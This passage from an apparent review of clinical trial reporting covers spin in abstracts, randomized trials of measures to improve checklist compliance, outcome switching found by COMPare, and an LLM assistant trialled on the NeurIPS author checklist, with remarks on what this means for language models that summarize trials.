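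The items that abstracts still rarely report mostly concern protection against bias. Audits can't show whether an author left out the method of randomization because it seemed too technical for an abstract, because it took up space, or because it was poor. They do show that authors often call a trial randomized without describing how it was randomized. Of 40 abstracts of COVID-19 trials, 37 mentioned random assignment, but only two explained how the investigators generated the sequence, and only one described how they concealed it.

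This weakens the argument that a checklist lets critical readers judge a trial for themselves. About one in 50 surgical or critical care abstracts describes how the investigators assigned patients.

### Spin in trials with null results

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) carried out the audit that later work on spin has followed. From 616 trial reports, they selected 72 with a clearly identified, nonsignificant primary outcome. They found spin in 18% of the titles, 38% of the abstracts' results sections, 58% of the abstracts' conclusions and half of the main-text conclusions.

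Later audits have also mostly examined trials with null results. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found spin in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology abstracts (53%). *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found it in 40 of 51 (78%), nearly always in the conclusions. The samples come from different specialties and cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that spin has become rare. Spin also influences readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, clinicians in a randomized experiment rated a treatment as more beneficial after reading an abstract with spin.

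Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Abstracts for reports of randomised trials of COVID-19 interventions had low quality*, studied the 40 COVID-19 abstracts mentioned above. Of the 27 with a nonsignificant primary outcome, 16 (59%) contained spin, and one of these used seven spin techniques. The most common technique in the results section was to emphasize a significant secondary outcome. In the conclusions, 12 abstracts claimed a benefit without taking the null result into account, and five went on to recommend the treatment.

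Another audit of COVID-19 trials from 2020 found much less spin. *Spin in randomized controlled trials of pharmacology in COVID-19*, by Oh, Jung and colleagues, considered only drug trials and reported spin in 34% of abstracts and 45% of main texts. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since 27 abstracts is a small sample, and some of the rest may be due to judgment. Wang and colleagues' two assessors agreed almost perfectly, but they had practiced together, and another team might judge the same abstracts differently.

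The higher figure for main texts matters for summaries because a model given the full report may encounter spin that was not in the abstract.

### Whether completeness and spin move together

If more complete abstracts also had less spin, a completeness score could stand in for a check on misleading conclusions. Wang and colleagues measured both in the same abstracts and found a median completeness of 8 of 16 items. They looked only for characteristics that predicted each measure and did not test whether more complete abstracts had less spin.

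Publication in a general medical journal, a higher impact factor and an origin outside Asia were each associated with higher completeness and less spin when analyzed separately. When the researchers analyzed the predictors together, only a longer abstract still predicted completeness, and only an origin outside Asia still predicted less spin. Abstract length did not predict spin even on its own. More room thus seems to help authors cover the checklist without making their conclusions more cautious, though the sample is too small to rule out an effect on spin.

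A direct test on these 27 abstracts would not have settled the matter either, because it could easily have missed a modest relationship. In a sample that size, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.38 in either direction to be statistically significant.

The pediatric dentistry abstracts, which averaged 4.6 of 16 items, were less complete than the COVID-19 abstracts, and more of them had spin. This hints at a link between completeness and spin, but the two audits had different assessors, and weak editing in a field could cause both problems. The evidence does not show that completeness and spin are correlated closely enough for checking one to replace checking the other. Even if they were, 16 of 27 abstracts with spin is too many for a developer to rely on the average.

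### Unreported steps

An audit also cannot show what happened in a trial. If a paper doesn't mention allocation concealment, it scores zero on that item whether the investigators used a central telephone service or left the allocation list on a desk. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a poorly reported abstract means a poorly designed study, since the full text often has the details. Full texts have gaps too, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the missing methods are often in a separate protocol or trial register, which their model did not see.

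The reverse error is possible too, since Srinivasan and colleagues assessed only whether an item was present and not whether it was accurate.

Rising scores may therefore mean that investigators are running better trials, or only that they are describing trials of the same quality more fully. Speich and colleagues found that the average surgical abstract from 2014–2016 did not adequately report about seven of the 15 items, so a model summarizing such abstracts would often need the "not reported" rule.

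## Randomized trials of measures to improve compliance

To find out which measures improve reporting, researchers have run trials that randomize manuscripts instead of patients. They typically assign some manuscripts to a new measure and the rest to the journal's usual process. Assessors who don't know which manuscripts received the measure then score the finished texts.

The least demanding measure is for a journal to name the standard in its instructions. A journal can also require authors to submit a completed checklist, remind peer reviewers of the items, or explain each item to authors while they write. The most demanding measure is to have someone check the text and send the authors specific requests. One would expect the effect to grow in roughly that order.

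Randomized trials of measures to improve compliance are rare. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) found 90 evaluations of such measures, only four of them randomized trials. The search covered papers up to March 2017, and at least six more trials have appeared since.

### Naming the standard

None of these ten trials compares authors who were only pointed to a checklist with authors who were given nothing. The best evidence on the effect of only naming a checklist is still the Cochrane comparison of journals that endorse one with journals that don't, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. In two trials of stronger measures, however, the control group received little more than the name of the standard, so its scores show how far compliance falls short under those conditions.

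Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 journals that mentioned CONSORT in their instructions but did not ask authors for a completed checklist. Revised manuscripts in the control group reported 47% of the items scored. The researchers had chosen items that authors often omit, so the manuscripts were probably more complete overall than this figure suggests.

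The other trial, GRReaT, involved researchers who were starting to write up various kinds of health study. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, sent the control group a document that named and linked to the right guideline for each study. This group fully reported 50% of the items.

### Demanding a completed form

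The largest trial, IICARus, tested a way to improve compliance with ARRIVE, a checklist for reports of animal experiments, at the journal *PLOS ONE*. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomized 1,689 manuscripts. Authors in the intervention group received an email telling them to complete the checklist and give the page number for each item before their manuscript could advance. If no form arrived, the journal asked once more and then let the manuscript through without one, and nobody compared the forms it did receive with the manuscripts.

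None of the 672 manuscripts the journal accepted, in either group, met all 38 items. Full compliance was a poor choice of primary outcome. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a rise from 1% to 10%, but if the items are independent, authors would have to meet each one about 94% of the time for 10% of manuscripts to be fully compliant (0.94³⁸ ≈ 0.10). The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant items in the control group and 39.5% in the intervention group.

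Only one individual item improved significantly. The share of manuscripts describing the animals' living conditions (temperature, light, food and so on) rose from 52% to 74%. Laboratories have these facts at hand and can add them in a sentence. The share stating whether the investigators had assigned animals at random rose from 29% to 42%, but this result was exploratory and not tested for significance. Reporting of blinded assessment stayed at 19%.

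Compliance rose on 29 of the 38 items, fell on six and did not change on three, for an average gain of 2.5 percentage points. The form probably had some effect, but a very small one. With it, manuscripts spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Inconsistent scoring may have hidden some of the benefit, since agreement between assessors ranged from almost perfect on some questions to worse than chance on one.

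WebCONSORT tested a checklist tailored to each trial. Authors revising a manuscript registered on a website, which randomly gave them one of two tools. The first combined the main CONSORT checklist with the extensions for their type of trial, and authors were supposed to report every item and submit the completed checklist to the editor. The second only produced CONSORT's flow diagram. Manuscripts in the checklist group reported 51% of the items scored, compared with 47% in the control group. The confidence interval for the difference excludes the 15-percentage-point gain the researchers had hoped for.

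The main weakness of the trial is that Hopewell and colleagues could analyze only 197 of the 324 manuscripts they had randomized. Editors had wrongly identified most of the others as reports of randomized trials. Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, treat this as a discovery in its own right and call for research on how to improve the work of editorial staff. More than a fifth of authors also chose the wrong extension or missed one they needed. The researchers could not find out how many authors had submitted the form.

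Struthers and colleagues describe a pilot study that may explain why checklist forms achieve so little. Twenty authors completed a checklist while submitting a paper, but only five then added anything to their methods section. In those five manuscripts, the share of items reported rose from 63% to 74%. The other 15 authors may have treated the form as a formality, and a completed form does not always match the paper.

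Other evidence favors forms. Hair and colleagues cite research on ten *Nature* journals whose reporting improved, compared with that of similar journals, after they made a different checklist mandatory at first revision. But the journals were not chosen at random.

### Reminding peer reviewers

Reviewers already read the manuscript, so asking them to look for missing items would add little work. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested this together with a second measure on 129 manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. For about half of the manuscripts, the reviewers received a letter suggesting that they use a reporting guideline. About half of all the manuscripts, chosen independently of the first group, went to an additional reviewer with statistical expertise.

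On a quality scale from 36 to 180 points, the letter improved manuscripts by 0.9 points (95% CI −0.3 to 2.1) and the statistical reviewer improved them by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7). The scale also covers style, organization and the importance of the findings, so these gains reflect more than completeness. Only three of the 115 manuscripts in the analysis reported randomized trials.

The letter listed several guidelines and left reviewers to choose among them. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a more precise reminder in two trials. In CONSORT-PR, reviewers at seven journals received an email that briefly described ten important and often neglected CONSORT items and asked them to check the manuscript for these items and request any that were missing. SPIRIT-PR did the same at *BMJ Open* for trial protocols,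 the plans investigators write before a trial, using ten items from SPIRIT, the corresponding checklist.

Neither reminder noticeably improved reporting. CONSORT-PR randomized 510 manuscripts and scored the 243 that were published. These reported 69.3% of the ten items with the reminder and 66.6% without it. SPIRIT-PR randomized 245 manuscripts and scored 178, and the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The precision-weighted average of the two differences is a gain of about 2 percentage points (−2 to 6), so a reminder is unlikely to add much more than half an item out of ten.

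The main weakness is that the results don't show at which step the intervention failed. Reviewers may have overlooked the reminder, which came in a separate email, or read it and done nothing. Authors may also have ignored reviewers' requests for the missing items. Speich and colleagues suspect that unpaid reviewers resist extra tasks and know reporting guidelines no better than authors do. They have collected reviewers' comments from some of the manuscripts to find out what happened.

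### Explaining items during writing

The COBWEB trial intervened earlier, before any text was written. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) gave each of 41 master's and doctoral students the protocol of a real trial and four hours to write its methods section in six parts. For three parts, chosen at random, an online tool displayed the relevant CONSORT item above the text box, with bullet points on what to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, the students saw only an empty box.

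The parts written with the tool averaged 7.1 on a 0-to-10 completeness scale, and the others averaged 5.0. The gain varied widely by topic.

| Part of the methods section | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trial design | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Randomization | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Participants | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Interventions | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Blinding | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Outcomes | 6.4 | 6.1 |

The differences for blinding and outcomes were not significant. Barnes and colleagues point out that students already did fairly well on both without help, which left less room for improvement. But the score for outcomes with the tool was 6.1, far below the maximum, so the explanations for that part may have been less useful.

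The researchers also scored the published articles on the same trials. The parts that students wrote with the tool scored 1.7 points higher than the corresponding published text, although the assessors knew which texts had been published.

The main weakness is that the score was closely tied to the tool. Assessors looked for keywords that the researchers had picked from each protocol, and the tool's bullet points told students what kind of information to provide, so anyone who followed the instructions could be expected to score higher. The setting was also artificial, because the students had no results to defend and no coauthors to satisfy. But they were writing from a single document about trials they had not run, which is close to a language model's situation.

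The scoring also included a version of the "not reported" rule. If the protocol lacked a piece of information and the student wrote that it was missing, the assessors counted it as completely reported.

GRReaT tested explanations of a reporting guideline's items under ordinary working conditions. The intervention group received a Word template that listed the items under the usual article headings and linked to explanations and examples. The control group received only the guideline's name and general advice. Prompts can differ in a similar way, either naming CONSORT or explaining its items. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% in the control group, but the difference was not significant.

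This result is weak evidence for or against the template, because Struthers and colleagues randomized 130 authors but could score only 37 manuscripts. Authors who finish and send in a manuscript may also be more diligent than those who drop out, in which case the trial mostly compared people who needed the template least.

### Checking the text and returning specific requests

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial that randomized 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. Authors in both groups had already submitted a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 of the manuscripts, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well used the checklist to find the passages on eight core items and judged whether each was adequate. He then wrote specific requests, with example sentences, which the editor sent to the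 authors with the peer reviews.

One request was for authors to specify who was blinded and "not just state that it was a double-blind randomised trial". An author can hardly satisfy that request by filling in a page number.

After revision, manuscripts in the intervention group adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the control group. The difference was 1.43 items after adjustment for the manuscripts' initial scores. Nine authors in each group submitted a revision. In the intervention group, six of these manuscripts reached full marks and two others improved. In the control group, three improved, by a total of four points. Three of those points came from ordinary reviewers' comments, so authors who had completed the form changed almost nothing on their own.

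The trial's main weakness is its small size. Blanco and colleagues also had to assign final scores to three manuscripts in each group that the journal rejected before revision. They subtracted each manuscript's initial score from eight because they considered rejecting a poorly reported trial an editorial success. This odd rule gives the worst manuscripts the highest final scores, but it did not create the effect, since the difference was larger (1.75 items) without the rejected manuscripts.

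The effect falls almost to zero (0.03 items) only in the worst case, where the three rejected manuscripts in the intervention group stay at their initial scores and the three in the control group reach full marks. That is very unlikely, since the only control manuscript with full marks after revision already had them before it.

Other evidence on checking is mixed. The statistical reviewers at *Medicina Clínica* improved manuscripts, but they gave general advice rather than working through a checklist. In a later trial at the same journal, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) added a review against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues cite this trial as showing a strong improvement, but in their scoping review, Blanco and colleagues describe the effect as slightly positive, smaller than expected and not significant. The journal's authors apparently complied better with ordinary reviews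 than with the reviews against guidelines.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* meta-analyzes the two trials at *Medicina Clínica* and finds a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (−0.22 to 0.61). But it pools an intervention that suggested guidelines in a letter with one that reviewed manuscripts against them, so it cannot show whether checking works better than reminding.

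The most impressive result comes from a dental journal and has no randomized control group. An associate editor at the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics* checked trial reports against CONSORT and returned them to the authors, repeatedly if necessary, until satisfied. Manuscripts could not move forward until then, so authors had little choice but to comply. According to the scoping review, 33 of 37 items reached perfect compliance.

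### How well the results fit the expected order

The table converts the results to percentage points of each trial's scale. The figure for IICARus is the difference between the two medians and has no confidence interval.

| Measure | Trial | What the control group had | Gain (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed form | IICARus | Usual process | 3 |
| Completed form, tailored | WebCONSORT | Tool for the flow diagram | 4 (−2 to 10) |
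| Reminder to reviewers | CONSORT-PR | Usual review | 3 (−3 to 8) |
| Reminder to reviewers | SPIRIT-PR | Usual review | 0.5 (−5 to 6) |
| Explained items | GRReaT | Name of the guideline | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| Explained items | COBWEB | Empty text box | 21 (15 to 27) |
| Specific requests | *BMJ Open* trial | Completed form and usual review | 18 (4 to 32) |

The results seem to fit two groups of measures better than five separate steps. Forms and reminders raised compliance by 4 points or less, while the measures tested in COBWEB and the *BMJ Open* trial raised it by around 20. The order within each group is uncertain. Reminding reviewers did no better than requiring a form, and explaining items in COBWEB did slightly better than checking in the *BMJ Open* trial.

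The gap between the groups is also uncertain. The *BMJ Open* result exceeds the WebCONSORT result by 14 points, with a rough 95% interval from −2 to 29. The trials also used different items, and their control groups differed at baseline. COBWEB had the easiest comparison because its control group had no guidance.

The case for checking checklists rather than only requiring them rests mainly on the design of the *BMJ Open* trial. Both groups had completed the form, so the gain shows what checking adds. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that WebCONSORT may have failed because it came too late, at the revision stage, but the requests at *BMJ Open* came at the same stage and worked. They also suggest that long lists overwhelm authors, which may be true, but CONSORT-PR used only ten items and still failed.

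A better explanation may be that authors and reviewers could easily ignore the weaker measures, whereas a request about a particular sentence is harder to ignore when it comes in a letter from the editor who will decide on the paper. This would also fit GRReaT, where authors could delete the template's prompts without anyone noticing. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

### The cost of checking and the limits of the outcomes

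The check at *BMJ Open* took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript for eight items. At the same rate, the 30 items of the 2025 checklist would take more than five hours. Software could reduce this time. The scoping review mentions StatReviewer, an automatic checker that four BioMed Central journals were piloting, and *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (2026) presents a language-model approach to assessing trial reports. But none of the ten randomized trials tested whether authors respond to a model's feedback as they did to the doctoral student's requests.

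Nearly all the trials also measured only whether information was present or how good the manuscript looked. At *BMJ Open*, the student compared the text with CONSORT but could not check what had happened in the trial. One of his example sentences said the investigators had created the randomization sequence in Stata, a statistics program. An author who no longer remembered the method could have adapted that sentence and received the point. COBWEB came closer to measuring accuracy, because a keyword such as "blocks of 4" had to match the protocol, but its score did not penalize false additions.

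Only one of the ten trials focused on whether papers agreed with an outside record. Jones and colleagues (2022), whose work Speich and colleagues summarize, gave peer reviewers the primary outcome that investigators had entered in a public trial register, so that reviewers could see whether the manuscript had changed it. Papers whose reviewers received this information agreed with the register no more often than papers whose reviewers did not.

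## Checks of completed checklists against papers and trial records

Authors make claims about their paper on a checklist form and claims about their trial in the paper itself. Researchers have tested these claims by comparing the form with the paper, the paper with the protocol or register entry that preceded the trial, and the label "randomized" with what investigators did with their patients.

A mismatch can have different causes. A careless author knows what an item requires but overlooks it. A confused author misunderstands the item and believes the text meets it. An author who games the checklist knowingly makes an untrue or unsupported declaration. A reminder may help a careless author and an explanation may help a confused one, but an author who is gaming will probably stop only if someone else checks.

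### The form against the paper

A few journals publish the CONSORT checklist that authors submitted, so anyone can compare it with the paper. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) did this for 12 randomly selected trials from *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLoS One*.

Six of the 12 teams had used an unsuitable checklist. Three of their trials had randomized whole groups of people, two had tested a treatment under everyday conditions, and one had tested a treatment other than a drug. CONSORT extensions for all three designs had been available for years, but none of the six teams used one.

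For the other six trials, the researchers graded six items that readers need to judge the risk of bias: outcomes, random sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding, the flow of participants, and losses and exclusions. They rated an item completely consistent if the paper reported what the authors had claimed on the form, partially consistent if some of the information was missing or was not in the place given on the form, and not consistent if the authors had claimed the item without adequately reporting it.

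Only one of the six papers was fully consistent on all six items. The most worrying mismatches concerned the random sequence and its concealment. One paper describes how the researchers made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked a card blindly for each participant. They marked allocation concealment as reported on their checklist, but the passage doesn't explain how they kept the assignment hidden.

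One in six is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 64%, so the study shows that mismatches occur but not how common they are. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a wrong page number was enough for a partial grade. The researchers compared the first form with the published paper, so they would have missed any gap that authors closed during peer review.

Comparing two documents also reveals little about motive. Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors were inattentive or struggled to interpret the items. They criticize the blinding item for opening with "If done", which may lead authors to think they have nothing to report if their trial was unblinded. The card example looks like a misunderstanding, because an author who wanted to deceive is unlikely to have described the cards. But when an item is missing, the documents look the same whether the author ticked the box without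 thinking or knew the claim was false.

The pilot study described in the previous section, in which 20 authors completed a form just before submitting to *BMJ Open*, provides a larger sample of items. *GoodReports* lists the results for each manuscript. After the authors had completed their forms, 117 of 312 methods items were still missing from the manuscripts, so a completed form did not show that a paper was complete. One manuscript reported none of its eight items before or after its author completed the form. The 117 missing items cannot all be counted as false declarations, because authors may have admitted some gaps on the form and some items may not have applied.

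Blanco and colleagues also suspect that the mere presence of a form reassures editors and reviewers. Ordinary peer review does miss a lot. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that, across 119 trial manuscripts, ordinary reviewers correctly classified an average of 5.0 of nine aspects of reporting, compared with 4.5 expected by chance. Junior reviewers with a CONSORT-based tool averaged 6.4. One of the nine aspects was whether authors had switched the primary outcome, which happened in 36 manuscripts (30%).

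### The paper against the protocol

CONSORT lets investigators change a trial's outcomes after it has begun, as long as they report the change and give their reasons.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 for undisclosed changes to its planned outcomes. CONSORT publicly listed all five journals as endorsers. The team took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if none was public, from the trial register. It counted declared changes as correct reporting.

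Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The team sent the journal a correction letter about each of these.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
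| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| **All** | **67** | **74 of 97** | **450 of 818** | **5.4** | **23 of 58** |

The 87% figure gives the same weight to a trial with one undeclared secondary outcome and a trial that dropped its primary outcome. The number of trials that left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether, 13 (19%), is a better measure of serious misreporting. The *BMJ* and *Annals* figures come from too few trials to rank those journals.

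The team did not test whether the changes made treatments look better. It cites a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favored statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

A model that faithfully summarizes a paper with a switched outcome will repeat the switch, and neither the model nor the reader can detect the switch from the paper alone.

### Replies from journals and authors

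The *New England Journal of Medicine* did best on primary outcomes but published none of the letters. It replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also said it lacked space for every planned outcome, although papers in the five journals added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. It suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

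*JAMA* published no letters either, because it considered them repetitive and too vague. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days, but its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were correctly reported. *Annals* posted all five of its letters online and warned readers not to rely on COMPare's assessments. It said it trusted protocols more than registers, but none of its five trials had a publicly available pre-trial protocol. The *BMJ* posted both of its letters online and formally corrected one paper.

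Some of the criticism of COMPare has merit. Register entries can be vague, and the team counted every time point as a separate outcome. In one trial that followed depression and anxiety over two years, this rule produced 21 unplanned outcomes. The rule inflates the counts, but without it authors could report whichever month looked best. None of the objections justifies dropping a primary outcome without saying so. The coding seems reliable, since the team published all of it and the feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies.

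A companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses* (2019), examines the replies of 20 teams of trial authors. Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and six of those added caveats or made further mistakes about the rules.

Some replies suggest a cause. One team wrote that it had left assisted vaginal delivery out of its analysis plan by mistake, which sounds like carelessness. Another team, which ran a blood pressure trial, argued that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone saw the unblinded data. It seems to have misunderstood the rule, because CONSORT requires authors to declare any change made after a trial begins. A different team blamed word limits for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, but its paper included 16 unplanned outcomes, so an innocent explanation is harder to find.

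Goldacre and colleagues decline to say how many of the replies were honest. They also describe a mixed case, "motivated misunderstandings", in which researchers don't fully understand the rules and don't want to learn them. Comparing papers with protocols is a good way to detect outcome switching, but the only evidence of motive comes from the replies of authors who have a reputation to defend.

### Investigators' own explanations

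Confidential interviews may produce franker answers. In *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) compared protocols with papers and then telephoned 59 trial investigators. Sixteen had analyzed planned outcomes but not reported them.

The researchers judged the omission unintentional in all but one case. In that case, the investigators had found increased harm among patients who received the treatment. They "buried" the finding, as one investigator put it, after discussing how service providers would react to it.

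"Unintentional" is a generous description of some of the others, who selected results on purpose. One investigator chose data by what "best advances the story", and another said the team would have reported the outcome if the difference had been significant. They apparently didn't understand that their selection would bias the evidence, as Smyth and colleagues concluded it did in 15 of the 16 trials. Misunderstanding can therefore lead to the same misleading paper as gaming.

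The figure of one deliberate case in 16 is probably an underestimate, because only 59 of the 268 investigators selected for the study took part, and those with something to hide had the most reason to decline. Investigators with industry funding were also less likely to take part than those with noncommercial funding (18% versus 31%).

### The label "randomized" against the conduct of the trial

A protocol records what investigators planned, not whether they carried out the plan. In *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009), Wu, Li and colleagues asked investigators how they had assigned their patients. The researchers searched a large Chinese database for trials of 20 common diseases published between 1994 and mid-2005. They found 3,054 different studies whose authors described them as randomized, and trained interviewers reached the authors by telephone for 2,235 of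 these.

Only 207 of these studies (9.3%) had used an accepted method of randomization. The often-quoted figure of 6.8% is a percentage of all 3,054 studies, which means counting a study as not randomized if its author refused or could not be reached.

The interviewers also asked what the authors knew about randomization. The researchers recorded a misunderstanding if an author had used an inadequate method but thought it correct, and deliberate mislabeling if the author admitted knowing the method was wrong or said that strictly following the random sequence had been impossible. By these rules, 1,913 authors (86%) had misunderstood randomization and 115 (5%) had knowingly mislabeled their study.

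This design separates misunderstanding from gaming more directly than the others, but it depends on honest answers. An author who had lied in print could claim ignorance on the telephone, which would make the count of 115 too low. The count could also be too high, because the classification had no category for carelessness, and some of the 115 may have planned a proper trial and lost control of the assignments without intending to deceive.

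Wu and colleagues were also strict about randomization, rejecting studies in which investigators tossed a coin in front of the patient. A fair coin produces random assignments, but an investigator who dislikes the result can toss again.

Memory is another problem, since some of the papers were more than ten years old. A later telephone study of Chinese psychiatric drug trials, *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics*, reports answers such as "I don't remember clearly, but I suppose so." Its interviewers sometimes had to offer a list of possible answers.

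Even with a generous allowance for such errors, most of these studies were not randomized trials. The share of genuine trials was 19% at university-affiliated hospitals and 1% at smaller hospitals, where most of the papers came from. All the trials of drugs awaiting approval were genuine, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the requirement that the Chinese drug regulator approve such trials. The figures describe one period in one country's journals, and the share of genuine trials was already rising.

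Readers could not have found most of these errors from the text alone. A summary that repeats the word "randomized" misdescribes the trial even though it is faithful to its source.

### An AI assistant for a conference checklist

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to answer a 15-question checklist about their paper and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that the researchers offered to authors that year. It was built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. For each question, the model received the paper, the author's answer and the justification. It returned comments and a rating, which only the authors saw.

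Volunteers used the assistant 234 times on 184 papers, about 1% of the 17,491 submitted to the conference. It flagged between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers for improvement in every paper, and at least 12 in more than half of them. Because it flagged most answers in every paper, its ratings are little help in finding false declarations.

*Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that 46 of 65 responding authors nevertheless found the assistant useful, fewer than the 59 who had expected to. In 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems, authors reported inaccuracy, often because the assistant had asked for content already in the paper. In 14, they said it was too strict.

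In the survey, 35 responses described planned changes. Fourteen authors intended to improve the justifications on the form, and six intended to add details about experiments, data or computing resources. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time and had rewritten at least one justification for 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length.

These authors may have been clarifying honest answers, and a justification that points to the right section is useful. But a longer justification does not add missing information to the paper. There was also no control group, so the assistant may not have caused all of the changes.

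Goldberg and colleagues also found that new justifications could raise the ratings on 14 of the 15 questions without any change to the paper. The assistant accepted some justifications that the paper didn't support. Authors could therefore have gamed the assistant, but this test can't show whether any did. The resubmissions don't show this either, because honest clarification and embellishment both make a justification longer.

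NeurIPS (2024) concluded on its blog that the assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review. Withholding the justifications from the grader could reduce the risk, because the grader would then have to find the information in the paper.

### The case for keeping the forms

Editors who defend checklists do so on grounds other than the accuracy of every form. Loder (2015) argues in *Elizabeth Loder on the proliferation of medical research reporting guidelines*, a post on the *BMJ*'s blog, that checklists reduce unexplained variation between papers, teach authors and editors what good research involves, and create moral pressure to report it well. She discloses that she helped develop several checklists. Her claims are plausible but hard to test, because such influence would spread slowly and reach authors who never filled in a form.

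Completed checklists can be defended on practical grounds because they work as an index to the paper. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, some journals check the form in the editorial office and others expect reviewers to do it. An editor who wants to know about allocation concealment can turn straight to the page listed on the form. Even a false entry is useful, because checking that page shows the editor that the information is missing.

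This benefit depends on the page numbers being right and on someone looking them up. Authors usually enter the numbers at submission, and revision and typesetting then make them wrong. Blanco and colleagues therefore propose that authors update the form before publication or cite sections and paragraphs instead. They add that an updated form would help systematic reviewers find what they need to assess bias. In *From Checklists to Tools* (2015), the editors of *PLOS Medicine* imagine a writing tool that would automatically record the location of each item.

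Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, defend checklists differently, arguing that they are meant to guide authors as they write. On this view, journals misuse a completed form when they treat it as proof of good reporting. The defense is fair, but it hardly applies to forms that authors first see on the day they submit.

Editors and readers need the protocol to detect a switched outcome, because neither an index nor good writing guidance can expose one. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit the protocol for publication with every trial. The journal told reporters that it had planned the change before COMPare raised its concerns.

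## What the human evidence predicts for language models

Whether language models will follow a checklist better than trial authors do depends partly on why authors fall short. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Refining reporting guidelines using behaviour change theory*, Harwood (2024) treats a reporting guideline as an attempt to change behavior, like a program to help smokers quit, and asks what prevents it from working.

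### Why authors fail to comply

Most of the evidence comes from 18 studies in which researchers described their experience with guidelines. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) brings these accounts together. For the thesis, Harwood also held seven workshops with staff of the UK EQUATOR Centre, which promotes reporting guidelines. The group listed 32 obstacles and traced each to a lack of capability, opportunity or motivation.

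Authors are less able to follow a checklist when its items are unclear. SQUIRE, a guideline for reports on improving health care, asks about the "theory" behind a project. Some users took this to mean how the project was supposed to work, and others took it to mean a management method such as Six Sigma. Two people who tested a draft skipped an item on missing data because they couldn't understand it. The explanatory documents could clear up this confusion, but some authors read only the checklist.

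Opportunity depends mostly on time and space. Many authors first see a checklist when they submit a paper, after the text is finished and possibly after the grant has run out. This may be why manuscripts in the *BMJ Open* pilot study, which Harwood cites, included 57% of the necessary items before their authors filled in the checklist and only 60% afterwards. Space is short even in full papers. One researcher called it unrealistic to cover every item in 6,000 words, and others had added the required details, but reviewers or editors suggested cutting them.

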